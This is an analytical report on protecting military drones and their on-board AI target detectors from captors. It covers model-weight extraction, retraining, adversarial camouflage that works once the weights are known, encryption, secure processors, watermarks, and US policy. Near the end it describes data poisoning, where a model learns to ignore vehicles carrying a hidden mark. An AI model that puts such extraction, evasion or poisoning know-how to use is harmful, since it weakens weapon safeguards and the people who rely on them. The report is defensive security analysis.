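A weakness in shared software can disrupt many cheap drones at once, even if none has been captured. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that hackers broke into the servers that distribute "1001", firmware that Russian forces use to convert consumer drones for war. The developers said the firmware itself was safe but advised operators to disconnect their terminals as a precaution.

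Mission data matters less on an attack drone than on a surveillance drone. Curtiss-Wright's *The Hidden Risk of Attritable Systems* warns that a captor could recover navigation routes, mission plans and imagery. The company sells encrypted storage, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. There is little reason to store old imagery on a drone that makes a one-way flight of 20 kilometres, and the drone's target is usually obvious once it has attacked. Its launch point is more sensitive, because the crew may still be there.

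### Ukrainian code against reuse

Ukraine may have found a cheap way to make captured drones less useful. *Ukraine's Trojan Horse Drones* (McNabb, 2025) was among the reports in April 2025 that Ukrainian forces were putting malicious code in their drones to stop Russia from reusing or studying them. According to a video described in Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations*, the code can damage USB ports, block reprogramming or let someone take over the drone remotely once a new crew flies it. In some cases it may also reveal the new operator's location.

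The evidence for this is thin. The video appears to come from Russian sources. The dev.ua article *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* relies on pro-Ukrainian users of X who had seen complaints on Russian Telegram channels, so the reports may all come from a few posts. The Russian crews had little reason to invent the problem, but they could have mistaken an ordinary fault for sabotage. Ukraine would benefit from the story even if it were false, because a crew that fears giving away its position may leave a captured drone alone.

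The claim about blocking reprogramming is easier to believe than some of the others, because many commercial control chips have a setting that does this and costs nothing to switch on. To reveal an operator's location, the drone would have to send a signal that Ukrainian forces could receive. Code could burn out a USB port only if the drone's circuits could deliver a damaging voltage.

Even if every claim about the code is true, it mainly prevents repurposing. Russian engineers could examine the drone in a shielded room with a computer they did not mind losing, and they might learn to remove the code from drones captured later. But if the code costs a few cents per drone and makes some Russian crews give up, it could easily be worth including.

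Such a lock might inconvenience American forces. Hegseth wants frontline troops to be able to swap software packages and modify their drones within 24 hours, and a chip that blocks all new software would prevent that. A chip that accepts only digitally signed software would be better, if someone can approve and sign a soldier's changes quickly.

### Which parts merit protection

The airframe, motors, batteries and ordinary cameras of a small attack drone do not merit anti-tamper protection, because an enemy can buy equivalents.

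Radio keys are worth protecting even on a drone that is built to be lost, and protecting them is cheap. Each drone can have its own key, valid for one mission and held only in working memory, so it is lost when the battery dies. A captor who extracted the key before then could not use it on any other drone. Managing the keys is a burden for a unit that launches dozens of drones a day, though software can automate much of the work.

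Navigation, targeting and swarm software is worth encrypting and signing, especially where the drone's existing chips can do this. A good laboratory will probably defeat these protections eventually, but if the manufacturer really does replace the software every few weeks, even a modest delay could leave the enemy with an old version. The launch point and other units' plans need no protection if nobody loads them onto the drone.

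Sealed enclosures and tamper sensors are rarely worth their cost on a $3,500 drone. The main exception is a drone that shares critical technology with a more valuable weapon, for example by running the same target-recognition software as a stealth aircraft. The Pentagon would then have to give the drone different software or protect it almost as well as the aircraft.

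## What can a captor do with an AI model found on a drone, and can it be protected?

The targeting software on an attack drone may include an on-board model, an AI model that runs on the drone's own computer. It is usually an object detector, which marks the objects it recognises in a camera image and gives each one a category and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.92". The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's structure, meaning which calculations use the weights and in what order, can run the model on another computer.

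A captor who copies the weights can also retrain the model or search for its blind spots. Examiners in Ukraine have removed computers capable of running AI from several kinds of Russian drone, and officials there say they have read software and images stored on some of them. No public report shows that anyone has copied a model from a captured drone and used it. But security researchers have copied thousands of models from phone apps, so the lack of a public example from a drone is weak evidence that models on drones are safe.

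### Where the weights are

A compact object detector might have ten million weights. At two bytes each, they take up 20 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. The drone stores them permanently, usually in a file that also describes the model's structure. When the drone starts, its computer copies them into working memory, and the processor reads them from there for every camera frame.

Working memory empties when a drone loses power, so a captor who finds a wreck with a dead battery has to get the AI model's weights from permanent storage. If they are unencrypted, this is ordinary forensic work. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a project in which Steve Watson of the company VTO bought three of each type of drone he studied. He copied the data from one without opening it, took the second apart to read data from its circuit board and cameras, and removed all the chips from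 the third to read them directly. Baibussinov, Abitova and Yesbergenov combined chip removal with standard forensic methods on 43 drone storage devices, from memory cards to solid-state drives.

A developer can also build the model into an ordinary program, so there is no separate file of weights to copy. This makes the captor's job harder, but researchers are working on tools that turn such programs back into models. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents one.

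A drone with a camera and a computer does not necessarily have an AI model on board. The Geran-5 that came down almost whole in a Ukrainian field carried a system called Susanin, which keeps the drone on its route by comparing camera images with stored reference images. Ordinary image matching can do this without an AI model. According to UA.News, the comparison runs on a cheap Chinese microcomputer in a plastic case, and a similar unit in another Russian drone was used to spot interceptors. Because the same kind of hardware can do different jobs, examiners have to read the software to learn what it does.

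### What examiners have recovered in Ukraine

Most of the published findings are about hardware, especially Nvidia's Jetson, a family of small computers designed to run AI. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes an early example in a Russian attack drone. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence found a newer version, the Jetson Orin, next to an infrared camera in a Shahed-136 shot down in Sumy Oblast, as Khrystoforov (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*. In August 2026, the agency found another in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71, but said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI, according to Levytska (2026) in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*.

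The evidence is better for the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* lists a Jetson Orin and a single satellite navigation module among the drone's parts. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, the drone could navigate using images loaded before flight, and the Jetson ran AI models on the camera's video.

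Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, cites Ukrainian analysis that found no parts for communicating with an operator in intercepted V2U drones. The drones also appeared to choose targets independently and to coordinate in groups by recognising markings on each other. A drone that does these things without a radio must have its software on board. This inference rests on the missing parts and the drones' behaviour, so it could be made without reading the model.

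The best-documented case is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a small Molniya drone flying toward a petrol station hit a wall and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that its operators had programmed it to fly to the station and let it choose an exact target there, most likely propane tanks. Ukrainian officials told him that the drone's Jetson Orin computer was not encrypted. They could see the terrain images it used to navigate and examine code that showed which kinds of target its training covered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that computers from intact test drones were not encrypted either.

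The only evidence of what was on the computers is the officials' account. Reporters photographed the modules in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins, but the photographs don't show which files the computers held. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

None of these accounts mentions the model's weights. The investigators probably had them, because a drone that recognises propane tanks without a link has to carry its weights, and these computers were not encrypted. But reading a list of target types is much easier than getting the model to run, and nobody has reported running it.

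The most relevant case for American technology is the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that costs about $5,000 to $12,000 and that Ukraine uses against Russian supply routes. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* says that Russia captured one and reverse-engineered the hardware, but did not gain the software that makes the drone effective. The article offers no evidence for the claim about the software. According to Lenta.ru's *В американских дронах нашли чипы из смартфонов* (2026), a Russian company that makes drone detectors told the news agency TASS that the Hornet's machine vision runs on a type of Qualcomm chip used in smartphones, though identifying a chip is much easier than reading the model.

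Yuri Knutov, a Russian commentator on air defence, claims that Russian engineers got further. According to Newsbash's *Когда посмотрели* (2026), he said that Russian forces used electronic warfare to make a Hornet land undamaged, and that its target-selection software allowed it to attack ambulances and other civilian vehicles when its battery ran low. Nobody has published the code, and Russia would benefit from the accusation even if it were false. Another Russian specialist had said a month earlier that the Hornet's visual navigation let it ignore Russian electronic warfare. Both claims could be true, because jamming might still cut the drone's link to its operator.

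The Russian accounts also differ on what the software they call PRISMA does. The detector company says it gives the drone machine vision, while Newsbash, citing CNN, describes it as a Palantir platform that shows drone routes and target coordinates. At least one description is probably wrong or incomplete, which is another reason to doubt that the public claims are based on a close examination of the code.

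### Running the model and retraining it

A captor could run the model on the drone's own computer or copy it to another computer of the same type. Jetson Orin modules cost as little as $249, so hardware is only a small obstacle. An army with no such software could gain considerably. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reports an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, a Ukrainian-American analyst, that letting drones fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres by themselves raised their success rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

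Most of Ukraine's models started as free, open-source ones, which Russia can download too. Ukraine then retrained them on its own classified footage, often for a particular part of the front and type of drone, because targets look different depending on the drone's altitude and camera. A captured model would therefore work less well on a different drone. It would also have learned mostly to recognise the captor's own vehicles, rather than the ones he wants to attack.

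A captor can use the model to test camouflage by photographing his trucks under different nets, running the pictures through it and choosing the net that gives the lowest confidence score. The test requires no special knowledge of AI, and he can repeat it as often as he likes without risking a truck.

To use the model against his enemy, he could retrain it with labelled pictures of the enemy's vehicles. For each picture, a program measures the model's error, *E*, and calculates how a small change in each weight, *w*, would affect it. It then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

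new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. After many pictures and steps, the model recognises the new targets. A model that already picks out vehicles from the air needs far fewer pictures than one that starts from random weights.

How much a captor saves by retraining a captured model depends on what else he could start from. If a free model is almost as good, he gains little. He gains more if the owner has found a way to make an accurate model small and fast enough for a cheap drone, since that takes engineering effort as well as data.

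A developer might also train a model not to attack certain things, such as ambulances. Research generally finds that a determined person who has the weights can remove such safeguards by retraining the model. If the restriction is written in ordinary code instead, the captor can delete it.

### Finding inputs that make it fail

A captor who wants a countermeasure can look for a deceptive input, an image or object designed to make the model fail. Finding one is much easier with the weights than without them, as a very simple detector shows.

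Suppose the detector multiplies the brightness of each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds the results, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a picture of a tank scores 1. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which people would hardly notice. If he knows the weights, he darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.0002, so together they lower it by 2, from 1 to −1, and the detector no longer reports a tank.

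An attacker who does not know the weights has to guess which pixels to darken. About half his changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. Together, 10,000 random changes typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of what he could achieve with the weights.

Real detectors have many layers of calculation, but the principle is similar. A developer calculates how each weight affects the error. An attacker who has the weights can use the same mathematics to find how every pixel affects the score in a single calculation, then adjust the picture while keeping the weights fixed. Without the weights, he could show pictures to an intact drone and watch how it responds, but he might need thousands of trials to learn as much.

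Experiments on phone apps suggest how much damage a captor could do with a recovered model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a 2026 review, describes a method that recovered 18 common models with 99 percent accuracy. Deceptive inputs made with the recovered models then reduced the target models' accuracy by an average of 88.65 percent.

On a battlefield, the attacker has to change something in front of the drone's camera because he cannot edit the image inside the drone. Researchers have hidden people from common detectors by having them hold or wear printed patterns. But a real object gives the attacker much less control than a digital picture. The drone may approach from any direction, a pattern that works at 50 metres may be a blur at 500, and mud, shadows or a printer's limited range of colours can spoil it. An attacker can allow for some of this by designing the pattern to work on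 average across many simulated views, but this usually makes it larger and more obvious to people.

A printed pattern is less useful against an infrared camera, which forms an image from heat, because two colours of paint at the same temperature can look alike. The Shahed examined in 2025 had such a camera. The attacker would need to change which parts of a vehicle look warm, perhaps with insulation or decoy heaters. The model's weights would help him choose the arrangement, but it would be harder to make than a printed pattern.

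Simple measures may also work without the weights. In Zaporizhzhia, where the Russian drones apparently look for propane tanks, defenders have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around the tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. They only needed to know what the drones were looking for. Nobody has published results on whether the sheets work. With a running copy of the model, the defenders could have tested different arrangements on it first.

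Building a drone's model from a public one creates a related weakness. *NeuroDeX* describes earlier research in which Huang and others compared models in Android apps with public models and used the comparison to design attacks. An enemy who correctly guessed which open-source model a drone's model was based on could start looking for weaknesses before capturing a drone. Retraining changes the weights, so some deceptive inputs designed for the public model would fail against the drone, but others might still work.

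### Working out what it learned from

The weights can also reveal something about the training pictures. Models are often more confident about pictures they were trained on, so a captor who has a set of candidate pictures can sometimes tell which ones the developer used. For example, he could test whether the model is unusually good at recognising a prototype vehicle that his army has shown only once.

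A captor could not recover all the training pictures from the model. If the developer used 100,000 pictures of one megabyte each, the collection would be 5,000 times as large as a 20-megabyte model. The model's weights mostly hold general patterns, though they can preserve traces of unusual or repeated pictures.

How much these traces matter depends on where the training pictures came from. Ukraine trains its models on classified battle footage, so the traces could reveal what its reconnaissance drones have seen. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told the New York Times that Russia had trained the Molniya model in virtual reality. That model probably holds fewer such secrets, because simulated pictures reveal little about real operations.

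A captor would usually learn more from the drone's other files than from the model. The list of target types shows what the owner wants to hit. Terrain images can show the drone's planned route and may also show how recently the owner photographed the area. Encrypting only the model's weights would leave these files readable.

### How often phone apps protect their models

Phone apps provide the best public evidence of how developers protect on-board models, because researchers can download apps in bulk. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), an early large study, analysed 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American app stores. Of those that ran AI models on the phone, 41 percent left the models unprotected. Some of the rest used the same encrypted model in several apps, and the researchers recovered encrypted models with what they called unsophisticated analysis. *NeuroDeX*, which cites the study,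 reports that models could be extracted from 66 percent of the protected apps. Together, the two figures imply that the models in about 80 percent of the apps with on-board models could be copied.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes a later, larger study that covered more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. It also describes a tool, DeMistify, that automatically extracts an app's model along with enough of the surrounding software to use it. The tool succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83 percent.

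Large companies can leave models exposed too. In *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), researchers recovered the model from SafetyCore, an Android component that detects sensitive images, by examining its stored files. They add that encrypting the file would not have been enough, because someone with full control of the phone can copy the model once the phone decrypts it.

These studies show that the techniques for finding and reusing on-board models are mature, and a captor with a working drone could adapt many of them. But we can't use the figures for apps to estimate how many military drones have weak protection. An app developer gives the model to every customer and may not care much if someone copies it. Researchers can also run an app on a working phone, whereas a drone may reach its captor broken or without power.

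### Encrypted weights and secure processors

Encryption is the least demanding defence, since a small computer can decrypt 20 megabytes at start-up in less than a second. Ukraine puts its guidance models on drones only in encrypted form, according to Breaking Defense. But as with encrypted flight software, the drone has to be able to decrypt the weights without a communications link, so a captor who gets the drone running can try to copy them from its working memory.

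A secure processor makes this harder by isolating part of the computer's memory from all other software, or encrypting what it keeps there. The model runs inside this protected area, so a captor who takes over the operating system still cannot read the weights. The model runs more slowly there, because protected areas are often small and a chip's fastest AI circuits may lie outside them. A detector that slows from 30 frames a second to five might lose a moving truck. The developer could buy a faster computer, but it would cost more and drain the battery sooner.

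If the model started as a public one, its owner could leave the public part exposed and protect only what retraining changed. The drone would then need less protected memory, and the captor would learn little from the exposed part, since he could have downloaded it anyway. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, cites TEESlice, a system that addresses the case where the attacker already has the public model.

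Secure processors have not held up well against people with physical access. In 2025, academic teams defeated the secure modes of current Intel and AMD server processors with inexpensive devices placed between the processor and its memory. The *Chypnosis* attack on programmable chips dates from the same year. A drone may use different chips, but its captor, like these researchers, can open the case and connect whatever he likes. He may not need to read the memory, since *SoK* also cites an attack that extracts a model by measuring the device's power consumption.

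Another defence is to lock the module to its owner's drones. RBC-Ukraine reports that TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance module that costs $50 to $100, works only with Ukrainian systems even if Russia captures it. The report does not explain how the lock works or cite a test of it. Such a lock is worth having at that price because it could stop a Russian soldier from plugging the module into his own drone, but it would not by itself stop a laboratory from copying the model's weights.

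### Keys that last for one mission

The owner can avoid leaving a permanent key on the drone by using a single-mission key, as with radio keys. The crew loads the key just before launch, and the drone decrypts the model into working memory and deletes the key. If the drone then loses power in a crash, the captor finds only an encrypted file.

The drawback is that the drone cannot load its model again if the computer restarts in flight. Without a link, it would have to continue with simpler guidance, such as flying to fixed coordinates. This risk may be acceptable on an attack drone that flies for less than an hour, but is more serious on a surveillance drone that stays up for a day.

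The crew also has to manage one more key for each drone. An expiry time on the key adds little protection, because a drone without a link has to rely on its own clock, which the captor may be able to set back.

A drone that lands with its battery still working is the hardest to protect, because the model's weights are still in working memory in readable form. Ukrainian officials say that some of the AI drones Russia tested failed to explode and stayed largely intact. An attack drone could erase its memory as soon as it stops moving. False alarms matter less here than on a surveillance drone, because an attack drone no longer needs its model after it hits the ground.

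### Keeping the model on a server

If the model runs on a server at the owner's base, a captor cannot copy its weights from the drone. The drone would send its video to the server, which would send back instructions. The server could also run a much larger and more accurate model than a drone could carry.

Running the model on a remote server fails as soon as an enemy jams the link, and drones carry models largely so that they can attack when that happens. The V2Us and the Molniyas apparently had no radio contact with an operator. Even a working link causes delay. The Hornet can dive at up to 300 kilometres an hour, or about 42 metres in half a second. A truck could drive out of its path while the server was still processing the last picture.

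An owner can still keep some things off the drone. In Ukraine, private companies train their models on government computers, so the battle footage stays there and only the finished model goes onto a drone. An owner can also keep the general model at the base and give each drone a small model that recognises only the targets for its mission, so that a captor gets less from one wreck. But the captor can collect several wrecks, and the owner has to train, test and distribute many versions instead of one.

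### Tracing a stolen model

A watermark helps an owner prove that someone has copied a model. In a common method, the developer chooses a set of secret pictures and trains the model to give a particular wrong answer to each. If a suspect model gives the same wrong answers, it is probably a copy. With 20 pictures and ten possible answers to each, an unrelated model answering at random would match all 20 once in 100 billion billion attempts. *THEMIS* (2025) proposes a way to add watermarks to models already on people's devices.

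A watermark has almost no effect on a drone's speed, weight or power use, and it works without a data link. But it cannot stop a captor from running or studying the model, and the captor may be able to weaken the watermark by retraining the model. Watermarks are most useful to a company that can take a thief to court. To check for its watermark in an enemy drone, a military would first have to capture the drone and get its model running despite any protection the enemy had added.

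If the model in each batch of drones had a different watermark, a match could show which batch the enemy had copied, and the owner would know which version to replace first. The watermark would not help if the enemy had only used the model to design camouflage, because there would be no copy to find.

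## Does the drone record suggest that fielded AI models will be under-protected?

Program managers have sometimes neglected to protect weapons from a captor, and an AI model on board a drone needs much the same protection, so the US might under-protect its models too. "Under-protected" here means having less protection than officials would buy if they knew what it cost and what it would prevent. An unprotected model is therefore not under-protected if an adversary would gain nothing by copying it.

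### The argument

1. **Ordinary tests do not reveal capture resistance.** A drone whose secrets are easy to extract flies as well as one whose secrets are safe.
2. **The people who pay for protection get little credit for it.** Their superiors judge them on cost, schedule and performance.
3. **Failure appears late, and often only to the adversary.** The owner may never learn that a captor has extracted anything.
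4. **AI models in fielded systems share these features.**

If all four premises are true, companies and program offices that skimp on protection will tend to win contracts and meet deadlines. Competition will then leave the models under-protected unless someone measures and rewards resistance to capture.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises would be equally true if protection were worthless. They explain only why nobody would notice if officials bought too little. The argument also needs a fifth premise, that protecting the models is worth more than it costs, which is probably true of some models and false of others. Even then, the argument predicts at most a tendency toward under-protection, since people who can't see the results of their spending can also buy too much, as GAO warned.

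### What ordinary tests reward

The first premise is well supported for cheap drones, since capture resistance was not an announced criterion in the second phase of the Drone Dominance Program. Ordinary tests can even put protected AI models at a disadvantage. Judges will notice if a detector runs more slowly because it is in protected memory, but the test will not show them any theft that the protection might have prevented.

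The Pentagon's measures of success have the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum Hegseth signed in January 2026, orders the department's AI office to track how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions (Department of War, 2026). It says future funding decisions "will principally be made on the basis of these metrics". If an adversary copied a model, none of these numbers would change until the adversary used the copy to defeat the weapon.

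Officials can test how well a captured drone protects its AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five levels of security for companies that develop the most capable AI models. At the fourth level, a company has people and automated tools try to steal its own weights. A program office could similarly give a skilled team an intact drone and record how many days the team needs to get a working copy of its model. A foreign laboratory might be faster, but the office could at least use the results to compare two designs.

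### Who pays, and who finds out

The second premise depends most on old evidence, GAO's audits of 2004 and 2008, neither of which covered AI models. The audits also support the first premise, because officials told GAO that reviewers did not always ask about protection.

More recent documents show what leaders want officials to value, not what officials do. Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum on small drones asked for officials to be rated on speed. The January strategy declares that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, which usually means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. It also lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The anti-tamper directive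 is Pentagon policy, not law, so the board could presumably waive it for an AI project, though the memorandum does not suggest that it should.

The strategy is good evidence that officials are under pressure to move fast, but weaker evidence that they will leave models unprotected. Much of it concerns general-purpose commercial models for planning, intelligence and office work. It does not mention model weights or anti-tamper protection, though its classified annex might. Lawfare notes that Hegseth included AI "employed securely" in his definition of responsible AI that month, and considers security one safety-related area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree.

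Companies have their own reason to protect a model, because they could lose sales if it is stolen. The second premise is therefore weaker for AI than for a stealth drone, where most of the loss falls on the government. Still, companies often leave models unprotected despite this commercial interest, as they do in many phone apps.

According to RAND, several leading AI companies had also publicly committed by 2024 to tie security to the risk a model presents, in policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how companies can protect the methods behind their models, suggests that most leading developers might already be taking the measures needed at the lower security levels.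 A company can keep such commitments on its own servers, but it has no control over a drone that the military flies over hostile territory.

The third premise has better evidence. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in national security. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. Those were mainly attacks on computer systems, where the victim may not know anything is missing. After a capture, the owner usually knows it has lost a drone, so it can assume the technology is compromised and start work on a replacement. This is harder for a unit that launches hundreds of attack drones a week, because it cannot tell which ones landed intact.

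The captor may also work faster than the owner expects. One project in the January strategy, Open Arsenal, aims to turn technical intelligence, including what analysts learn from foreign equipment, into weapons "in hours not years". This is only a goal, but if the Pentagon thinks it is achievable, it should expect its adversaries to try the same with American equipment.

### Why losing a model can be worse

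Iran took more than two years to copy even the RQ-170's shape. A captor who has extracted a 20-megabyte model can copy it in seconds without a factory, and every copy will perform exactly like the original on the same type of computer. He can also send it to an ally with a better laboratory while keeping it himself, which he could not do with an airframe.

A small model is also harder to guard than the models RAND had in mind. RAND assumes that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to detect or prevent. One of its measures is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to remove one terabyte but only 20 seconds to remove a drone's object detector. A captor who has opened the drone and connected his own equipment can also bypass the limit.

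RAND's second level is meant to stop only moderate efforts by professional hackers, but it includes storing weights on servers and never on local devices. A drone with an on-board model cannot meet that condition. The fifth level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND considered it "currently not possible" in 2024. These standards were written for the world's most capable AI models, and holding a $4,000 drone to them would be excessive. But the comparison suggests that an owner should expect a well-equipped state to extract an on-board model eventually.

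The weights may also reveal some of the innovations that went into the model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. A captor could use those innovations in its own models long after the captured one was out of date.

### Why it can matter less

An owner can replace a model much more easily than a wing. The January strategy calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It also requires AI systems to have standard, documented interfaces so that another company can replace a component. This should make it easier to remove a compromised model, though the documentation could also help a captor who obtained it. Replacing the model may not solve the problem, because a new one built from the same base model and mostly the same pictures may have some of the same blind spots.

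A captor also gains less from a model if that model or an equivalent is public. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that its developer has released publicly. Even a secret model may soon have a public equivalent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

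Epoch AI based this on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the data and counted an open model as having caught up if it won at least 5 percent of the comparisons. This rule favors open models, and the gap grows to six months if the open model's score has to be higher than the leading model's.

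The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that companies do not always release their best closed models. The gap also depends on the task. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual and spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

These figures may not apply to a military object detector, because Epoch AI compares general-purpose models on tasks that anyone can attempt. A detector's advantage may come from years of secret infrared footage, and public models will not catch up in four months if their developers have nothing similar to train on. But if the military started from a public model and added ordinary pictures, an adversary may already have something as good. Outsiders can't measure the gap because they can't test the secret model.

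The secrecy of the footage also matters, because an adversary who stole it could train his own detector and would gain less from capturing the American one. Hegseth wants many more people in the department to use its data, and called data hoarding "a national security risk", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy limits this access to cleared users with a valid purpose, but an adversary could still steal the footage from one of them.

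More importantly, Epoch AI's estimate covers only what a captor gains by copying a model. He could not use a public model with the same overall ability to learn exactly which camouflage net defeats the American one. He would need the American weights or a model that closely resembles them. Even if copying the model saved him only four months, he could exploit the weaknesses he found for as long as the US kept flying it.

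Under-protection is therefore most worrying when the owner trains a model on secret data, installs it on many weapons and rarely updates it. If a missile spends ten years in storage with the same target-recognition model, an adversary who extracts the model in the second year has eight years to prepare. By contrast, a detector built from a public model and replaced every month may need only simple encryption.

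### Will anyone measure it?

Congress has started to require some of the measurement that is missing, according to the argument. The National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets US defense policy, was enacted on 18 December 2025 with several sections on AI security. Section 1512 requires a Pentagon-wide policy on protecting AI systems from threats such as tampering and data leakage. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) reports that the policy must include standards for testing and auditing. The law gives the Pentagon 180 days to write the policy, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). A review of existing protections was due in Congress by 31 August 2026. The review must identify gaps and recommend any extra resources the Pentagon needs, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

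Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI systems it acquires, and expressly includes model weights in its definition of those systems. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering could do. It also requires a plan with "metrics for measuring progress and effectiveness". The Pentagon must then write the resulting requirements into its contracts.

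It is uncertain how much this will protect the model on a captured drone. Section 1513 does not mention battlefield capture, although "theft" could cover it. The contract requirements will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. They could make a company deliver its model encrypted, but soldiers will decide where the drone flies and how they handle the keys. The framework must also prioritize the most capable AI systems, and a 20-megabyte object detector is unlikely to be one of them, even if many weapons depend on it.

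Congress was also worried about delay, so the Pentagon must weigh the benefits of new security requirements against how much they would slow AI development. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the law sets no deadline for finishing the framework. Under the law, the framework should build on CMMC where feasible. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside audits in July 2026, and the Department of War's *About CMMC* says that the review of the program will prioritise "speed to capability". A framework that relies on companies' self-assessments would be a weak solution to a problem that arises because outsiders can't see how good the protection is.

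Another section of the NDAA requires a framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Lawfare warns that the Pentagon may put less emphasis on safety in implementing the requirement than the text suggests.

Some proposals would go beyond these rules. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), that lists the theft of model weights first among the AI incidents it covers. A senior official would also have to confirm, before approving an autonomous weapon for use, that the Pentagon had tested it under realistic conditions, "including adversarial conditions where feasible". The House Armed Services Committee's early draft of next year's defense law contains a program for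 reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, as well as a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The House passed its version on 22 July, but the Senate's had stalled, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026).

### Does the argument extend to other hidden properties?

Ordinary tests can miss properties other than capture resistance. Suppose a company trains a detector mostly on summer footage, and it passes a Pentagon test in August. In January, it fails to recognise half of the vehicles in snow. The first two premises fit this case well, because the test did not reveal the problem and waiting for winter would have delayed the program by months.

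The third premise fits much less well. During a war, American soldiers would see their drones miss within days and would have every reason to complain, so pressure to fix the detector would build quickly. In peacetime the weakness could stay hidden for years, because nobody would be using the detector against real targets in snow.

The argument applies better to weaknesses that an enemy can discover first and has reason to keep secret. He might find a paint pattern that hides a truck from the detector and save it for an important battle. He might also tamper with the training pictures so that the model learns to ignore any vehicle with a certain mark. The model could then pass every test until the enemy paints the mark on his vehicles. Section 1513 includes such data poisoning among the risks its framework must cover.

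Civilians harmed by a model's errors have no reason to stay silent, but they may have no way to reach the officials who could correct the model. Journalists and investigators can make up for this, as they did after the Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, but only when they can get to the wreckage and work out what the software did.

### When the adversary's success is visible

The best reply to the argument is that adversaries cannot always use what they learn without revealing that they know it. If American drones start missing every truck under a new kind of net, their crews will report it. The manager's performance figures will fall, and the pressure to perform that once discouraged protection will become a reason to add it. On this view, competition leads to under-protection only until the first serious failure.

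Some of the record supports this reply. After China obtained the EP-3E in 2001, the US quickly replaced nearly all of the affected encryption keys. Officials may also respond to losses that the public never hears about. RAND's experts, for example, knew about the secret attacks they described. And Congress included model weights in Section 1513 before anyone had publicly shown that a captor had copied a model from a drone and used it, so policymakers don't always need a visible disaster before they act.

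But captors choose much of what their enemies see, so public embarrassment could lead officials to spend money on the wrong problem. After seeing an intact drone on television, for example, they might pay for explosive charges to destroy the airframe when encrypting the software would have protected more.

Pressure to improve protection after a failure also helps hardware more than it helps a model. If a captor is still working out how to reproduce a stealth coating, better protection on the next drone can keep him from getting a second sample. If he already has a model's weights, better protection helps only later models. An owner who can replace a model within a month might reasonably accept this risk and fix problems as they appear. But if the model is in a missile that has been in storage for ten years, the owner might not notice a problem until a salvo misses.
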